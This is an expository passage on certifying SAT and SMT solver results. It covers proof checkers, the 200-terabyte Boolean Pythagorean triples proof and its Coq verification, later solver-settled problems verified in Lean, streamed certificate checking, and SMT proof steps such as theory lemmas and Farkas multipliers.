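The older checkers are harder to rank because results vary with the certificates. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues measured average speeds of 3 megabytes per minute for the Coq checker and 207 for the ACL2 checker. Tan and colleagues later tested the checkers on 102 unsatisfiable problems from a 2019 competition, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per stage. drat-trim converted 97 of the proofs to LRAT. cake_lpr accepted all 97, the ACL2 checker 96 and the Coq checker 36. The ACL2 checker was slightly faster than cake_lpr on average. Generating and checking proofs was about 3.5 times as fast with GRAT as with cake_lpr, partly because the GRAT converter used eight threads.

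The checkers' speed ranking changes on proofs with many RAT steps. For the mutilated chessboard of size 60, cake_lpr took 11 seconds and the ACL2 checker took 4,885. The ACL2 checker also did badly in Lammich's tests, where it processed only 66 certificates in 14.5 hours and accepted 57. Those certificates came straight from the solver and had not been trimmed by drat-trim, which may explain part of the difference.

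### The SAT Competition's rule

The SAT Competition did much to make certificates routine by requiring them. Tan and colleagues date the competition's use of DRAT checkers to 2014, and by 2017 DRAT was the required format.

An unverified checker leaves room for doubt. In 2017 the ACL2 checker rejected 11 LRAT proofs that drat-trim had produced from DRAT proofs it had accepted. The Coq checker also rejected seven of the LRAT proofs and ran out of time on the other four. Since drat-trim checks each step before it writes the LRAT hints, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues concluded that drat-trim probably had bugs.

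The 2020 competition used cake_lpr to validate its proofs. Tan and colleagues attribute the choice to its strong guarantees and to how easy it is to compile and use. Solvers can still write DRAT, and two commands then check the result:

```
drat-trim input.cnf input.drat -L input.lrat
cake_lpr input.cnf input.lrat
```

A solver that writes LRAT directly can skip the first command. Both programs read the formula from the original file, so if drat-trim misreads a number, cake_lpr still checks the proof against the formula it parsed itself.

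The choice of checker also limits which solving techniques entrants can use. Lammich notes that one top solver in 2023 needed more than RUP steps. A competition that used only lrat_isa would have had to reject that solver's proofs. The competitions also use CakePB, which checks pseudo-Boolean proofs.

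## What did the Boolean Pythagorean triples proof establish?

A Pythagorean triple consists of three positive whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Colouring the odd numbers red and the even numbers blue does not work, for example, because the triple 6, 8 and 10 is all blue.

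Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that no such colouring exists. Their theorem gives the exact point at which it becomes impossible:

- The numbers from 1 to 7824 have a colouring without a one-coloured triple.
- The numbers from 1 to 7825 do not.

Any colouring of all positive whole numbers would include a colouring of the first 7825, so the second statement answers Graham's question. Earlier SAT work on similar problems had computed limits that a theorem already guaranteed to exist. Here, nobody knew whether a limit existed, and the best earlier result was a colouring up to 7664.

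A program can check a colouring up to 7824 in a second. For 7825, the certificate takes up almost 200 terabytes.

### From triples to clauses

The formula has one variable for each number, which is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple gives two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, they are

```
3 4 5 0
-3 -4 -5 0
```

The first line requires at least one of the three numbers to be red, and the second requires at least one to be blue. There are 9,472 triples up to 7825, so the formula has 18,944 clauses. It has only 6,494 variables, because the other numbers are not in any triple and can have either colour. A 19-line C program writes the formula. Only seven of the triples contain 7825, so the formula with no solution has 14 more clauses than the one for 7824.

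Two changes made the formula easier to solve. The first removes triples that can always be given two colours. For example, the number 3 occurs only in the triple 3, 4, 5, so the solver can drop both of that triple's clauses. If a colouring of the remaining triples gives 4 and 5 the same colour, 3 can be given the other one. Now 5 occurs only in 5, 12, 13, so that triple can be dropped too. Repeating this step removes 2,136 triples and leaves 14,672 clauses with 3,745 variables. In the certificate, these removals are ordinary deletion lines. The recolouring is needed only for 7824, where the solver has to turn its solution into a colouring of all the numbers.

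The second change uses the symmetry between the colours. Swapping red and blue turns any valid colouring into another, so the solver can fix one number as red. Heule and colleagues chose 2520, which occurs in the most triples. The clause x₂₅₂₀ does not pass the RUP test, so the certificate needs RAT steps to justify it.

### Cube-and-conquer

The simplified formula was still far too hard for one solver, so Heule and colleagues split it into cases. Each case, called a cube, is a list of literals that the solver assumes to be true.

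*The Science of Brute Force* (Heule and Kullmann, 2017) illustrates the method with a smaller problem, which is to colour the numbers 1 to 9 so that no three different numbers with a + b = c have the same colour. There are 512 colourings, but six cubes are enough to rule them all out. In three of them, 1 is blue, and the other three are the same with the colours swapped. Unit propagation refutes each cube:

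| Cube (with 1 blue) | Forced colours | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 blue | 2 and 4 red, 6 blue, 7 and 9 red | 2 + 7 = 9, all red |
| 3 red, 5 blue | 4 and 6 red, 2 and 7 blue | 2 + 5 = 7, all blue |
| 3 red, 5 red | 2 and 8 blue, 6 and 9 red | 3 + 6 = 9, all red |

For the triples problem, propagation alone does not refute the cubes, so a solver has to run on each one. Cube-and-conquer therefore combines two kinds of solver. The "conquer" solver uses conflict-driven clause learning and concentrates on variables involved in recent conflicts, which works well when the formula has a short refutation but tends to work badly otherwise. The "cube" solver uses look-ahead, an older method. Before each split, it tries both values of many variables, propagates each one and measures how much the formula shrinks. This is slow, but it finds splits that make both halves easier. It keeps splitting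 until the cases have short refutations, and then the conquer solver takes over.

How well the cube solver splits the problem depends on how it measures progress. All clauses in the simplified formula have three literals, so setting a variable shortens some of them to two. The solver gives each new two-literal clause a weight, which is higher if its literals are likely to become false, because when one does, the clause forces the other to be true. Let H(x) be the total weight when x is true, and H(¬x) the total when x is false. The solver splits on the variable with the largest product H(x) · H(¬x), which is large only if both values produce useful clauses.

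Heule tuned the constants in these weights by hand. The team had estimated that the whole computation would take 300,000 CPU hours with the solver's default settings, but it took about 35,000 with the new settings. They also did not eliminate variables, because this step, which usually helps SAT solvers, would have produced clauses longer than three literals.

The splitting had two levels:

1. The cube solver divided the formula into exactly one million cubes, which took about 1,000 seconds on one core. It stopped splitting a branch when it contained about 3,000 two-literal clauses. Some branches reached this point much sooner than others, so the cubes have between 12 and 49 literals.
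2. It then split each cube again, which produced billions of smaller cases. For each of the million cubes, a single conquer solver went through the smaller cases in turn, keeping its learned clauses from one to the next.

Splitting took 21,900 CPU hours and solving took 13,200. The million cubes are independent, so the team could spread them over 800 cores of the Stampede supercomputer in Texas and finish in about two days. On the same cubes, the combined method was on average about twice as fast as look-ahead alone, and on the harder cubes it was often about a hundred times as fast as clause learning alone.

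### One proof from a million

Each solver run refutes the formula only under the assumptions in its cube. To prove something about the formula itself, the solver adds the negation of the cube to every clause it logs. In the small example, one cube assumes that 3 is red and 5 is blue, so each logged clause gets the extra literals ¬x₃ and x₅. The empty clause at the end becomes ¬x₃ ∨ x₅, which follows from the formula alone and rules out this cube. The solver must also keep the formula's own clauses, because the other cubes need them.

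Negating the three cubes in the table gives the clauses x₃, ¬x₃ ∨ x₅ and ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₅. Any assignment that the cubes missed would satisfy all three clauses. No assignment does, and a proof of this is also a proof that the cubes cover every assignment.

The certificate for the triples problem joins three parts in this order:

- the proof for the simplifications and the choice of colour for 2520,
- the proofs for the million cubes, each ending in a negated cube, and
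- a refutation of the million negated cubes, which ends in the empty clause.

All three parts are in DRAT, so they can be joined end to end. Checking the cube proofs with drat-trim took about 16,000 CPU hours, slightly more than solving took.

The cube proofs account for nearly all of the 200 terabytes. Compression reduced them to 14 terabytes, which was still too much to share, so the team published the cubes instead. Because the cubes form a tree, they can be stored using one literal per cube, and the archive was only 68 gigabytes. Anyone with the archive could regenerate the proofs in about 13,000 CPU hours and then check them, without repeating the splitting, which had taken the most computation.

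### The formal check in Coq

The DRAT certificate shows that a particular formula has no solution. The theorem also depended on an informal argument about colourings, an unverified C program that wrote the formula, and scripts that combined the files. The checker had no correctness proof either. In *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp set out to replace these steps with proofs in Coq, although they did not think any of the steps was wrong.

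They had already done the largest part of the work. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, used a verified checker to confirm that all the cubes are unsatisfiable and that they cover every case. This established the theorem on the condition that the formula was the right one. The later paper removed the condition by proving four things:

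- **The encoding.** A Coq function lists the triples below a given limit and writes two clauses for each. Any valid colouring of all positive whole numbers satisfies the resulting formula for every limit. If the formula for one limit has no solution, there is therefore no such colouring.
- **The removal of triples.** The proof follows the recolouring argument above. An unverified program extracted the list of numbers to use from the original log, but a wrong list would do no harm. The Coq function drops a triple only after confirming that one of its numbers occurs nowhere else.
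- **The choice of colour for 2520.** The checker accepted only RUP steps, so it could not have handled this step. A short Coq proof about swapping the colours covers it.
- **Cube-and-conquer.** If a formula has no solution under any of the cubes, and the negated cubes together have no solution, then the formula has none.

The team still had to show that 1,000,001 formulas are unsatisfiable, one for each cube and one to show that the cubes cover every case. They regenerated the solver's proofs, totaling 175 terabytes, from the published cubes. A modified drat-trim then added hints in the GRIT format, LRAT's predecessor, increasing the total to 389 terabytes.

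Even one large proof was too big to load into memory at once, so the checker read each proof as a "lazy list", fetching the next line only when it needed it. Memory use never exceeded 67 megabytes. Errors in the 389 terabytes of proof data could only make a check fail.

| Stage | CPU days |
|---|---|
| Regenerating the proofs | 508 |
| Adding hints | 871 |
| Checking the million cubes | 2,608 |

Checking that the cubes cover every case took another 12 minutes. The stages add up to about 11 CPU years, although Cruz-Filipe and colleagues give the total as around 13. In a test on 2 per cent of the cubes, a C program using the same algorithm and hints was about a hundred times as fast, so most of the checking time was overhead from running code extracted from Coq. The Coq development is only 1,946 lines long.

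The result combines Coq theorems with a million runs of a program that Coq translated into OCaml, so it is not a single Coq theorem. Users have to trust that translation. They also have to trust that the researchers ran the checker on every cube, because no verified program checked that all of them were covered. The runs used the original formula files, and verified code later confirmed that these matched the formulas defined in Coq.

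### Does an unreadable proof count as mathematics?

Graham accepted the result and gave Heule the cheque in May 2016. That month a news report in *Nature*, which Norman (2016) reposted as *Marijn Heule Uses Texas' Stampede Supercomputer to Crack 200-Terabyte Math Proof*, questioned whether it was really maths. The objection, which did not concern the proof's correctness, was that mathematicians are trying to understand why things are true, and a computer that ticks off cases does not help them. Kullmann said that the solution gives no underlying reason why the colouring is impossible and leaves open whether the number 7825 means anything. Heule recalls in Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025) that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, called it "the most disgusting proof ever".

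*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) groups the Boolean Pythagorean triples proof with other computer proofs that needed extensive computation and produced large proof objects, and compares its formal verification with that of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture. Heule and colleagues point out that mathematicians had devised the core of the argument for the Kepler conjecture, whereas a solver's proof is, to a human reader, "a giant heap of random information".

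The computation did yield one piece of explanation. In every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7824 in which 2520 is red, 2,304 numbers always have the same colour. Among them, 5180 and 5865 are red, while 625 and 7800 are blue. Both pairs form a triple with 7825:

5180² + 5865² = 7825² and 625² + 7800² = 7825².

The red pair forces 7825 to be blue and the blue pair forces it to be red. Anyone can check this last step with a calculator, but the only known proof that those four numbers must have these colours is another large computation.

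In the interview, Heule replies that mathematicians overvalue understanding and undervalue trust. Nobody understands all of mathematics, he argues, so mathematicians already build on results that others have checked for them, and they can also build on a machine-checked proof, which is more trustworthy than most proofs on paper. Heule and Kullmann add that the same methods show that hardware and software are safe. Finding a bug in a chip is like finding a valid colouring, and proving that there is no bug is like proving that no valid colouring exists. In such cases, they argue, knowing the answer is more important than understanding it, as long as the answer can be trusted.

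They also suggest that there may be no better proof. In 2017 nobody knew of an ordinary proof, for any number of colours, that a limit exists for Pythagorean triples. A year earlier, Heule and colleagues had asked whether the theorem has a proof that people can read, or whether a gigantic case analysis is the best possible.

The argument from trust is a good reason to accept the theorem, and it is convincing for chips, where an engineer needs an answer about one particular design. It is a weaker argument that understanding is overrated, because understanding a problem can help people settle cases that computation cannot. In 2014 a 13-gigabyte computer proof solved one case of the Erdős discrepancy problem, and a year later Terence Tao solved the whole problem with a conventional proof. For Pythagorean triples, computation may be unable to go beyond two colours. Heule and Kullmann report a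 valid colouring with three colours up to 10 million, so if three colours eventually fail, they do so above that number. They concede that we might never know whether three colours are always enough.

Checking tools can aid understanding as well as trust, because they can also make results smaller. *Brute trust* (Heule, 2018) describes how Heule used them to shrink a network that needs five colours until it had 553 points, which he considers a step towards understanding why colouring the plane requires at least five.

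### Rechecking the proof today

If people trust a proof without understanding it, it matters whether others can repeat the check. Szeider reports that in August 2026 the project page was still online but its link to the 68-gigabyte archive no longer worked. The University of Southern Denmark's web page for the Coq work, *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, offers the formalisation for download but refers readers to the original authors' site for the original data.

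Copies of the archive may survive elsewhere, and the theorem does not depend on it. The formula is easy to regenerate, and any set of cubes will do if it covers every case. But without the archive, anyone who wants to check the result has to redo the splitting. At the original speeds, this increases the computing time from about 29,000 CPU hours to about 51,000, or just under three days on 800 cores. The rerun would also produce a new proof with its own cubes, rather than check the original one. Anyone without access to that much computing time has to rely on the published reports that the earlier checks succeeded.

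## How does a huge solver run become a usable theorem?

The Coq check of the Pythagorean triples result ended with a set of Coq theorems and, separately, a million program runs. Solvers have since settled other open problems, one with a certificate about ten times as large. Researchers have also found ways to turn all the runs behind such a result into one theorem in a proof assistant.

### Schur, Keller and the empty hexagon

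The Schur number S(k) is the largest n for which one can colour the numbers from 1 to n with k colours so that no a, b and c of the same colour satisfy a + b = c, where a and b may be equal. For example, S(2) is 4. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue (1 + 1 = 2), 4 must be red (2 + 2 = 4) and 3 must be blue (1 + 3 = 4). This leaves no colour for 5, since 1 + 4 = 5 rules out red and 2 + 3 = 5 rules out blue.

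Heule (2017) proved in *Schur Number Five* that S(5) = 160. There are 2,447,113,088 valid ways to colour the numbers up to 160 with five colours, and none of them extends to 161. Heule split the problem into about ten million cubes, which took just over 14 CPU years to produce and solve. The certificate takes up 2.18 petabytes in compressed LRAT. Producing the LRAT files and checking them with a verified ACL2 checker took another 36 CPU years.

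The checker handled the pieces in separate runs, so Heule had to join the results. Each run returned the formula as the checker had read it, and he used diff, a standard Unix tool that finds differences between files, to compare this with the intended formula. He then used cat, which joins files, to collect the ten million clauses that the runs had proved, and ran the checker on a refutation of the whole list. The link between the runs therefore depends on these tools and on someone using them correctly. He left the encoding unverified because it takes only a dozen lines of C.

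Keller conjectured in 1930 that whenever identical cubes fill n-dimensional space without gaps or overlaps, two of them must share a complete face. In the plane, this means that any tiling by equal squares contains two that share a whole edge. By 2002 mathematicians knew that the conjecture holds up to dimension six and fails from dimension eight on. *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues, 2019) showed that it also holds in dimension seven.

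The proof of Keller's conjecture in dimension seven relied on earlier work that had turned the conjecture into a question about a network. The network's nodes are the seven-digit strings with digits from 0 to 5. Two nodes are linked if they differ in at least two positions and differ by exactly 3 in at least one. The conjecture is false in dimension seven if and only if there are 128 nodes that are all linked to each other. A solver showed that no such set of nodes exists, and a verified checker confirmed the certificates. SAT Live's *Keller's conjecture for dimension 7 solved using SAT* (2020) gives their size as about 200 gigabytes.

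The network has so many symmetries that the formula is very hard to solve without symmetry breaking. The certificate covers much of the symmetry breaking, but Brakensiek and colleagues did the first part on paper because it is hard to express in clauses. One step in the paper part uses the fact that the conjecture holds in dimension six. Heule told Communications of the ACM that solver bugs typically come from unsound symmetry breaking, so he insisted on including these arguments in the published proof.

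Heule and Scheucher (2024) settled the empty hexagon problem in *Happy Ending*. They proved that among any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, some six form a convex hexagon with none of the others inside it. A set of 29 points with no such hexagon was already known, so 30 is the exact bound. The best earlier upper bound was 1,717.

Points can be anywhere in the plane, so there are infinitely many arrangements to rule out. The formula describes an arrangement using one variable for each group of three points. The variable is true if the path through the three points from left to right turns anticlockwise. These turns determine whether six points form an empty hexagon. *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original argument for the encoding was only a sketch with several gaps.

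Subercaseaux and colleagues filled the gaps with a proof in Lean. Given any 30 points without an empty hexagon, the proof constructs an assignment that satisfies the formula, so if the formula has no solution, no such points exist. The proof also justifies the shortcuts in the encoding. For example, six points form an empty hexagon exactly when all 20 triangles between them are empty, but the formula only has to check four of those triangles.

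They then solved the formula again. A solver solved 312,418 cubes and sent each certificate straight to cake_lpr, so the certificates didn't have to be stored. This took 25,876.5 CPU hours, or about three CPU years. Solving another formula, which took 20 seconds, confirmed that the cubes cover every case.

### Three ways into a proof assistant

At this point the team had a Lean proof that the hexagon theorem holds if a certain formula is unsatisfiable. They also had a verdict from cake_lpr for every cube. A Lean proof cannot use these verdicts because they are the output of a program run outside Lean. A Lean theorem has a name and an exact statement, and any later proof can cite it. A lemma can also combine theorems about separate cubes into one about the whole formula, whereas Heule had to join his verdicts with file tools.

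The simplest way to bring a verdict into Lean is to state it as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Szeider reports that the hexagon formalisation did this. The theorem then depends on the trusted bases of both Lean and cake_lpr, and on the code that writes the axiom. That code is the weak point, because nothing in Lean links the axiom to the checker's run. If the code wrote the axiom for the wrong formula, Lean would still accept it.

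Lean can also replay the certificate, with the kernel checking a proof step for each line. The command `lrat_proof` in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, does this for certificates that contain only RUP steps. This adds nothing to the trusted base, but the proof inside Lean grows with the certificate. In Szeider's tests, the command ran out of memory on a 63-megabyte certificate for the pigeonhole problem with ten pigeons and nine holes.

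The third way is to run a verified checker inside Lean, such as the LRAT checker in Lean's core library. The command `native_decide` compiles the checker, runs it and records the outcome as an axiom, so trusting the theorem also means trusting Lean's compiler and runtime.

Native evaluation also adds an axiom, but a much narrower one, which states only that a single computation, written out in Lean, returned "true". A proved lemma derives from this result that the formula is unsatisfiable, and the formula in the computation is the same one as in the theorem. Lean can list all the axioms behind a theorem, so readers can see where a proof used native evaluation. Rocq can also run compiled code inside a proof, but it does not record this as an axiom.

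Szeider thinks that choosing between cake_lpr and native evaluation changes what users have to trust, but not how much. cake_lpr avoids relying on an unverified compiler, but it requires trusting the code that writes an axiom, and a slip there seems more likely than a compiler error that happens to turn a failed check into a successful one. Native evaluation is therefore probably safer for most purposes.

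*An End-To-End Verification of Keller's Conjecture* (Gallicchio, Codel and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean proof that starts from cubes in space and covers every dimension. The symmetry breaking in each dimension relies on the result for the dimension below, so the proof works up from dimension two to dimension seven. Up to dimension five, a verified checker inside Lean produces complete Lean proofs within seconds. For dimensions six and seven, the team used separate verified checkers.

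Gallicchio and colleagues also had to decide how much of the mathematics to prove by hand. The original result used published theorems to restrict the network to the digits 0 to 5, and these theorems would have been difficult to prove in Lean. The team instead improved the encoding until a solver could handle the digits 0 to 127, which requires only a simpler argument. This version took 229 hours to solve and 125 hours to check.

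They split the symmetry breaking in a similar way. Long chains of symmetry arguments are tedious to prove in Lean because each step has to preserve everything that earlier steps have fixed, but a program can check them in the SR format. One of the symmetries cannot be expressed in SR, so the team used Lean to prove the steps that depend on it, then switched to SR for the remaining steps.

### A checker that can stop and resume

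Running the checker natively on a whole certificate takes about 16 gigabytes of memory per gigabyte of certificate. Splitting the formula into more cubes helps only to a point, since some cubes still have certificates of many gigabytes. lrat-catcher, which Szeider used in the speed comparison in an earlier section, avoids this memory problem by checking a certificate in pieces.

The two-line LRAT proof for the clauses x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y, ¬x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y shows how this works. Suppose the checker stops after the first line, which adds clause 5 (x). It saves its state, which consists of clauses 1 to 5. Each half of the proof then gives a theorem of its own:

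- **First half.** If clauses 1 to 5 have no solution, then clauses 1 to 4 have none.
- **Second half.** Clauses 1 to 5 have no solution, because the empty clause follows from them.

Together, the two theorems show that the original formula is unsatisfiable. With more pieces, each middle piece gives a theorem like the one for the first half, linking the state after it to the state before it.

Nobody has to trust the saved states, because each theorem specifies its starting and ending states, and the checker compares the state it actually reaches with the specified ending state. In one test, Szeider corrupted a six-piece check in ten ways, such as by changing a digit in a saved state or swapping two pieces, and Lean rejected all ten. When he deleted four of the six finished pieces, Lean rebuilt only those four and arrived at the same theorem.

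The tool can read a stored certificate or take one from the solver as it runs. Its checking function takes as input a "feed", which supplies the certificate block by block. Because nobody keeps a streamed certificate, Szeider proved soundness for every possible feed. If the function returns "true" for a formula with any feed, the formula is unsatisfiable. A garbled or malicious stream can therefore make the check fail, but it cannot make the function return "true" for a satisfiable formula.

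Streaming adds 171 lines of trusted code, which read the data and pass it to the checker. Even if this code delivers the wrong data, the theorem still holds, so users only have to trust that the code does not corrupt the running program in some other way. Szeider also tried a truncated stream, a stream with garbage in it and a solver that he killed halfway through. None of them produced a theorem.

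### Memory, cubes and cost

Even a streamed check can need more and more memory, because the checker stores each clause at the position given by its number and a deleted clause leaves a gap. In a 491-gigabyte certificate for a bound on a Ramsey number, at most 0.2 per cent of all the clauses added were in use at any one time.

lrat-catcher can therefore close the gaps at regular intervals, which Szeider calls compaction. He proved that the checker's state has the same solutions before and after. The clauses have new numbers afterwards, so another program has to adjust the rest of the certificate. That program needs no proof, because a wrong number can only make a step fail. On the 491-gigabyte certificate, compaction reduced peak memory from 23 gigabytes to 3.67 and increased CPU time by 45 per cent.

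Compaction is useful mainly for very long certificates. For one 16.8-gigabyte cube, it saved only about half a gigabyte of memory and increased the running time from 12 minutes to 23.

To combine cubes, lrat-catcher uses the same argument as the Coq proof for the Pythagorean triples, but it also makes sure that no cube is missing. Each cube has its own Lean theorem, and Lean will not accept the final theorem without all of them.

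In the earlier speed comparison, lrat-catcher took about 15 times as much CPU time as lrat_isa. This difference matters less when the checker runs alongside the solver. For the 58.7-gigabyte certificate, solving and checking together took 347 minutes, 18 per cent longer than solving alone.

### The hexagon theorem that Szeider does not claim

In the largest test, the empty hexagon, Szeider solved the 312,418 cubes again and streamed all 174 terabytes of certificates into Lean without storing them. Every check succeeded, but he does not claim the resulting theorem, because the axioms behind it contradict each other.

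Lean refers to each stream through a constant whose contents are hidden from its logic. The axiom for a cube states that the checker refuted that cube when it read this constant. The version of lrat-catcher that Szeider ran on the hexagon used one such constant for all the cubes. Its axioms together therefore imply that the same stream refutes hundreds of thousands of different formulas, which is impossible. Each axiom is harmless alone, but anything follows from contradictory axioms, so deriving a theorem from all of them does not show that it is true.

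The current version gives each import its own constant, but using it for the hexagon would require solving all the cubes again. The checks were sound, so the run still confirms the solver's part of the hexagon result as a collection of verdicts. Even without the flaw, the theorem would have covered only the formula, because Szeider took the encoding from the earlier formalisation and did not connect the two proofs.

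### Five results from statement to certificate

Szeider also completed five smaller projects in which the problem's statement, its encoding and the proof that the encoding is right are all in Lean:

| Result | Cubes | Certificates | Solving (CPU hours) | Import into Lean (CPU hours) | Certificates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey number R(4,4) = 18 | 1,024 | 85.5 GB | 6.5 | 3.3 | 85.5 GB |
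| Queens on a 19 × 19 board | 262,144 | 566 GB | 34 | 22 | 95.9 GB, compressed |
| Keller network, digits 0 to 5 | 21,557 | 773 GB | 51 | 199 | 204 GB, compressed |
| w(2;3,17) = 279 | 770,893 | 2.78 TB | 224 | 111 | none |
| w(2;3,18) = 312 | 909,558 | 25.9 TB | 4,045 | 1,087 | none |

The classic Ramsey result, from 1955, is that any group of 18 people includes four who all know each other or four who are all strangers to each other, while some groups of 17 include neither.

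The Keller network is the only case in which importing took longer than solving. The certificate for the symmetry-breaking clauses took 180 of the 199 hours, probably because it uses RAT steps, for which a checker has to search the whole formula. Szeider's theorem covers only the network, while Gallicchio and colleagues' proof also covers the link to cubes in space.

The queens problem asks for the fewest queens that attack every square of a board, and for the number of ways to place them, counting rotations and reflections as the same. For the 16 × 16 board, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a standard reference, still listed 43 ways in August 2026. But in 2025 Taha Rostami and Curtis Bright had used a SAT solver and found 371. Their computation relied on clauses that the solver had added without proof. Szeider solved the problem again without those clauses, and his Lean theorem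 confirms the count of 371.

The last two results are van der Waerden numbers. The number w(2;3,k) is the smallest n such that any red-and-blue colouring of the numbers 1 to n contains three evenly spaced red numbers or k evenly spaced blue ones. Tanbir Ahmed computed both values in 2010, and the larger took 13.6 CPU years. In Szeider's k = 18 run, 19 of the 909,558 cubes exceeded a 24-hour limit. He split each of them into 256 smaller cubes and applied the lemma about cubes again.

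The theorem for k = 18 depends on Lean's three standard axioms and 914,425 more from native evaluation. Szeider argues that the number makes no difference, because the added axioms all rely on the same compiler and runtime. That is right as long as the axioms are consistent with each other, but in the hexagon run they were not.

### When nobody keeps the certificates

Subercaseaux and colleagues kept none of the hexagon certificates, and Szeider kept none for the van der Waerden numbers. A reader can inspect the Lean statement and the list of axioms, but has to solve the cubes again to confirm that the checks succeeded.

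If the certificates aren't kept, a new run can produce others that are equally good evidence for the theorem. Any solver can write them, and the run needs little disk space because the certificates can be streamed. Keeping certificates also doesn't always save much work. For Schur number five, checking the stored LRAT files alone took 15.6 CPU years, slightly more than solving the problem had.

Faster checkers make stored certificates more useful, however. Szeider estimates that checking the hexagon certificates takes about a fifth as long as solving the cubes. If he still had the 174 terabytes of certificates, he could rebuild the theorem in about a sixth of the computing time of a complete new run. Stored certificates would also help if a checker had a bug, since another checker could read the same files.

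lrat-catcher can store the text of moderately sized certificates inside the Lean files, so anyone can recheck the theorem without a solver. Larger certificates are expensive to store for long, but it makes sense to keep them at least until others have examined the tool that checked them.

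## How are the answers of SMT solvers certified?

An SMT certificate contains a SAT certificate, along with reasons for the clauses that the SAT part takes as given. An SMT solver assigns a Boolean variable to each of the formula's atoms, which are basic statements such as a = b or x ≥ 3. A SAT solver searches for truth values that satisfy the clauses, while theory solvers check whether the atoms can have those values together. If they can't, a theory solver adds a clause, called a theory lemma, that rules out the combination. The lemma holds for all numbers, functions or strings, whatever constraints the formula places on them.

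The solver's learned clauses pass the RUP test as before, but RUP cannot justify four other kinds of step:

- **Preprocessing and rewriting.** Before and during the search, the solver simplifies the formula, and it has to turn the result into clauses.
- **Theory lemmas.** Each one needs a reason from the theory it belongs to.
- **Instances.** From a statement about every number j, the solver derives the same statement about a particular number.
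- **New symbols.** If the formula implies that something exists, the solver gives it a name.

Real solvers have many such steps. Barbosa and colleagues count 34 preprocessing passes in cvc5, the successor to CVC4. The cvc5 string solver alone has 72 kinds of inference and 183 rewrite rules.

### Equality and congruence

The first section gave an example with three statements: a = b, p(a), and not p(b). Let variable 1 stand for a = b, variable 2 for p(a) and variable 3 for p(b). The eDRAT format, which Hitarth, Codel and colleagues (2024), in *Extending DRAT to SMT*, introduced, extends DRAT to SMT. After some lines that define the three variables, an eDRAT certificate for this example is

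```
a 1 0
a 2 0
a -3 0
t -1 -2 3 0
0
```

The letter `a` marks a clause from the formula and `t` marks a theory lemma. The lemma here is that if a = b and p(a) hold, then p(b) holds. The last line adds the empty clause, which passes the RUP check because the first three clauses make every literal of the lemma false. Without the lemma, the formula would set three unrelated variables without contradiction.

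The checker still has to confirm the lemma. It uses the congruence rule, by which equal arguments give equal results. Philipp gives a more detailed, eight-step certificate for the same example. One step derives p(a) = p(b), and another derives p(b) from that equality and p(a).

Solvers find such lemmas by keeping equal terms in groups and recording a reason whenever they merge two groups. In an example from Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, the formula contains e = u, e = g(f(a)) and a = b, but denies that g(f(b)) = u. Congruence gives f(a) = f(b) and then g(f(a)) = g(f(b)), so g(f(b)) is in the same group as u, which contradicts the formula. The solver traces the recorded reasons back and writes the lemma

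¬(e = u) ∨ ¬(e = g(f(a))) ∨ ¬(a = b) ∨ g(f(b)) = u.

The lemma leaves out the intermediate equalities. A checker can work them out again, or the certificate can list them.

### Linear inequalities and Farkas multipliers

No real numbers x and y satisfy all three of these inequalities:

1. x + 2y ≤ 4
2. x − y ≥ 2
3. y ≥ 1

To prove this, we move everything to one side, multiply each inequality by a suitable number and add the results:

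| Inequality | Multiplier | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 − x − 2y ≥ 0 | 1 | 4 − x − 2y |
| x − y − 2 ≥ 0 | 1 | x − y − 2 |
| y − 1 ≥ 0 | 3 | 3y − 3 |

The variables cancel and the sum is −1. A sum of non-negative numbers cannot be negative, so the inequalities contradict each other. The multipliers 1, 1 and 3 certify the theory lemma that at least one of the three inequalities is false.

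Farkas' lemma guarantees that non-negative multipliers like these exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no real solution. If some inequalities are strict, the contradiction may be 0 > 0 instead of −1 ≥ 0. Finding the multipliers requires solving a system of inequalities, usually with the simplex method, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

Testing each lemma separately also makes errors easy to locate. Hitarth and colleagues give the example of a certificate that contains the lemma x > 0 ∨ x < 0, which is false when x is 0. Their program finds no multipliers for it and reports the line number.

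Proofs about integers also need a rounding step. The inequalities 2x ≥ 1 and 2x ≤ 1 have the real solution x = ½, so no multipliers refute them. But if x is an integer, the first implies x ≥ 1 and the second implies x ≤ 0. Combining these rounded inequalities with multipliers 1 and 1 gives the contradiction −1 ≥ 0.

### Instances and new symbols

An example from program verification combines all of these steps. Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct, translates a program and its claimed properties into SMT formulas, called queries. Shah and colleagues consider a loop that goes through a list a and maintains an upper bound, ub. Before the loop reaches position i, every earlier element should be at most ub. The loop then replaces ub with ub′, the larger of ub and a[i]. The query states that the bound is correct before this step and wrong after it. The solver refutes it as follows:

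1. If the new bound is wrong, it fails at some position. The solver names this position j₀, so 0 ≤ j₀ < i + 1 and a[j₀] > ub′.
2. Suppose j₀ < i. The old bound applies to every position before i, and the instance for j₀ gives a[j₀] ≤ ub. Since ub ≤ ub′, this contradicts a[j₀] > ub′.
3. Otherwise i ≤ j₀ < i + 1. Both are integers, so j₀ = i, and congruence gives a[j₀] = a[i]. But a[i] ≤ ub′, which is again a contradiction.

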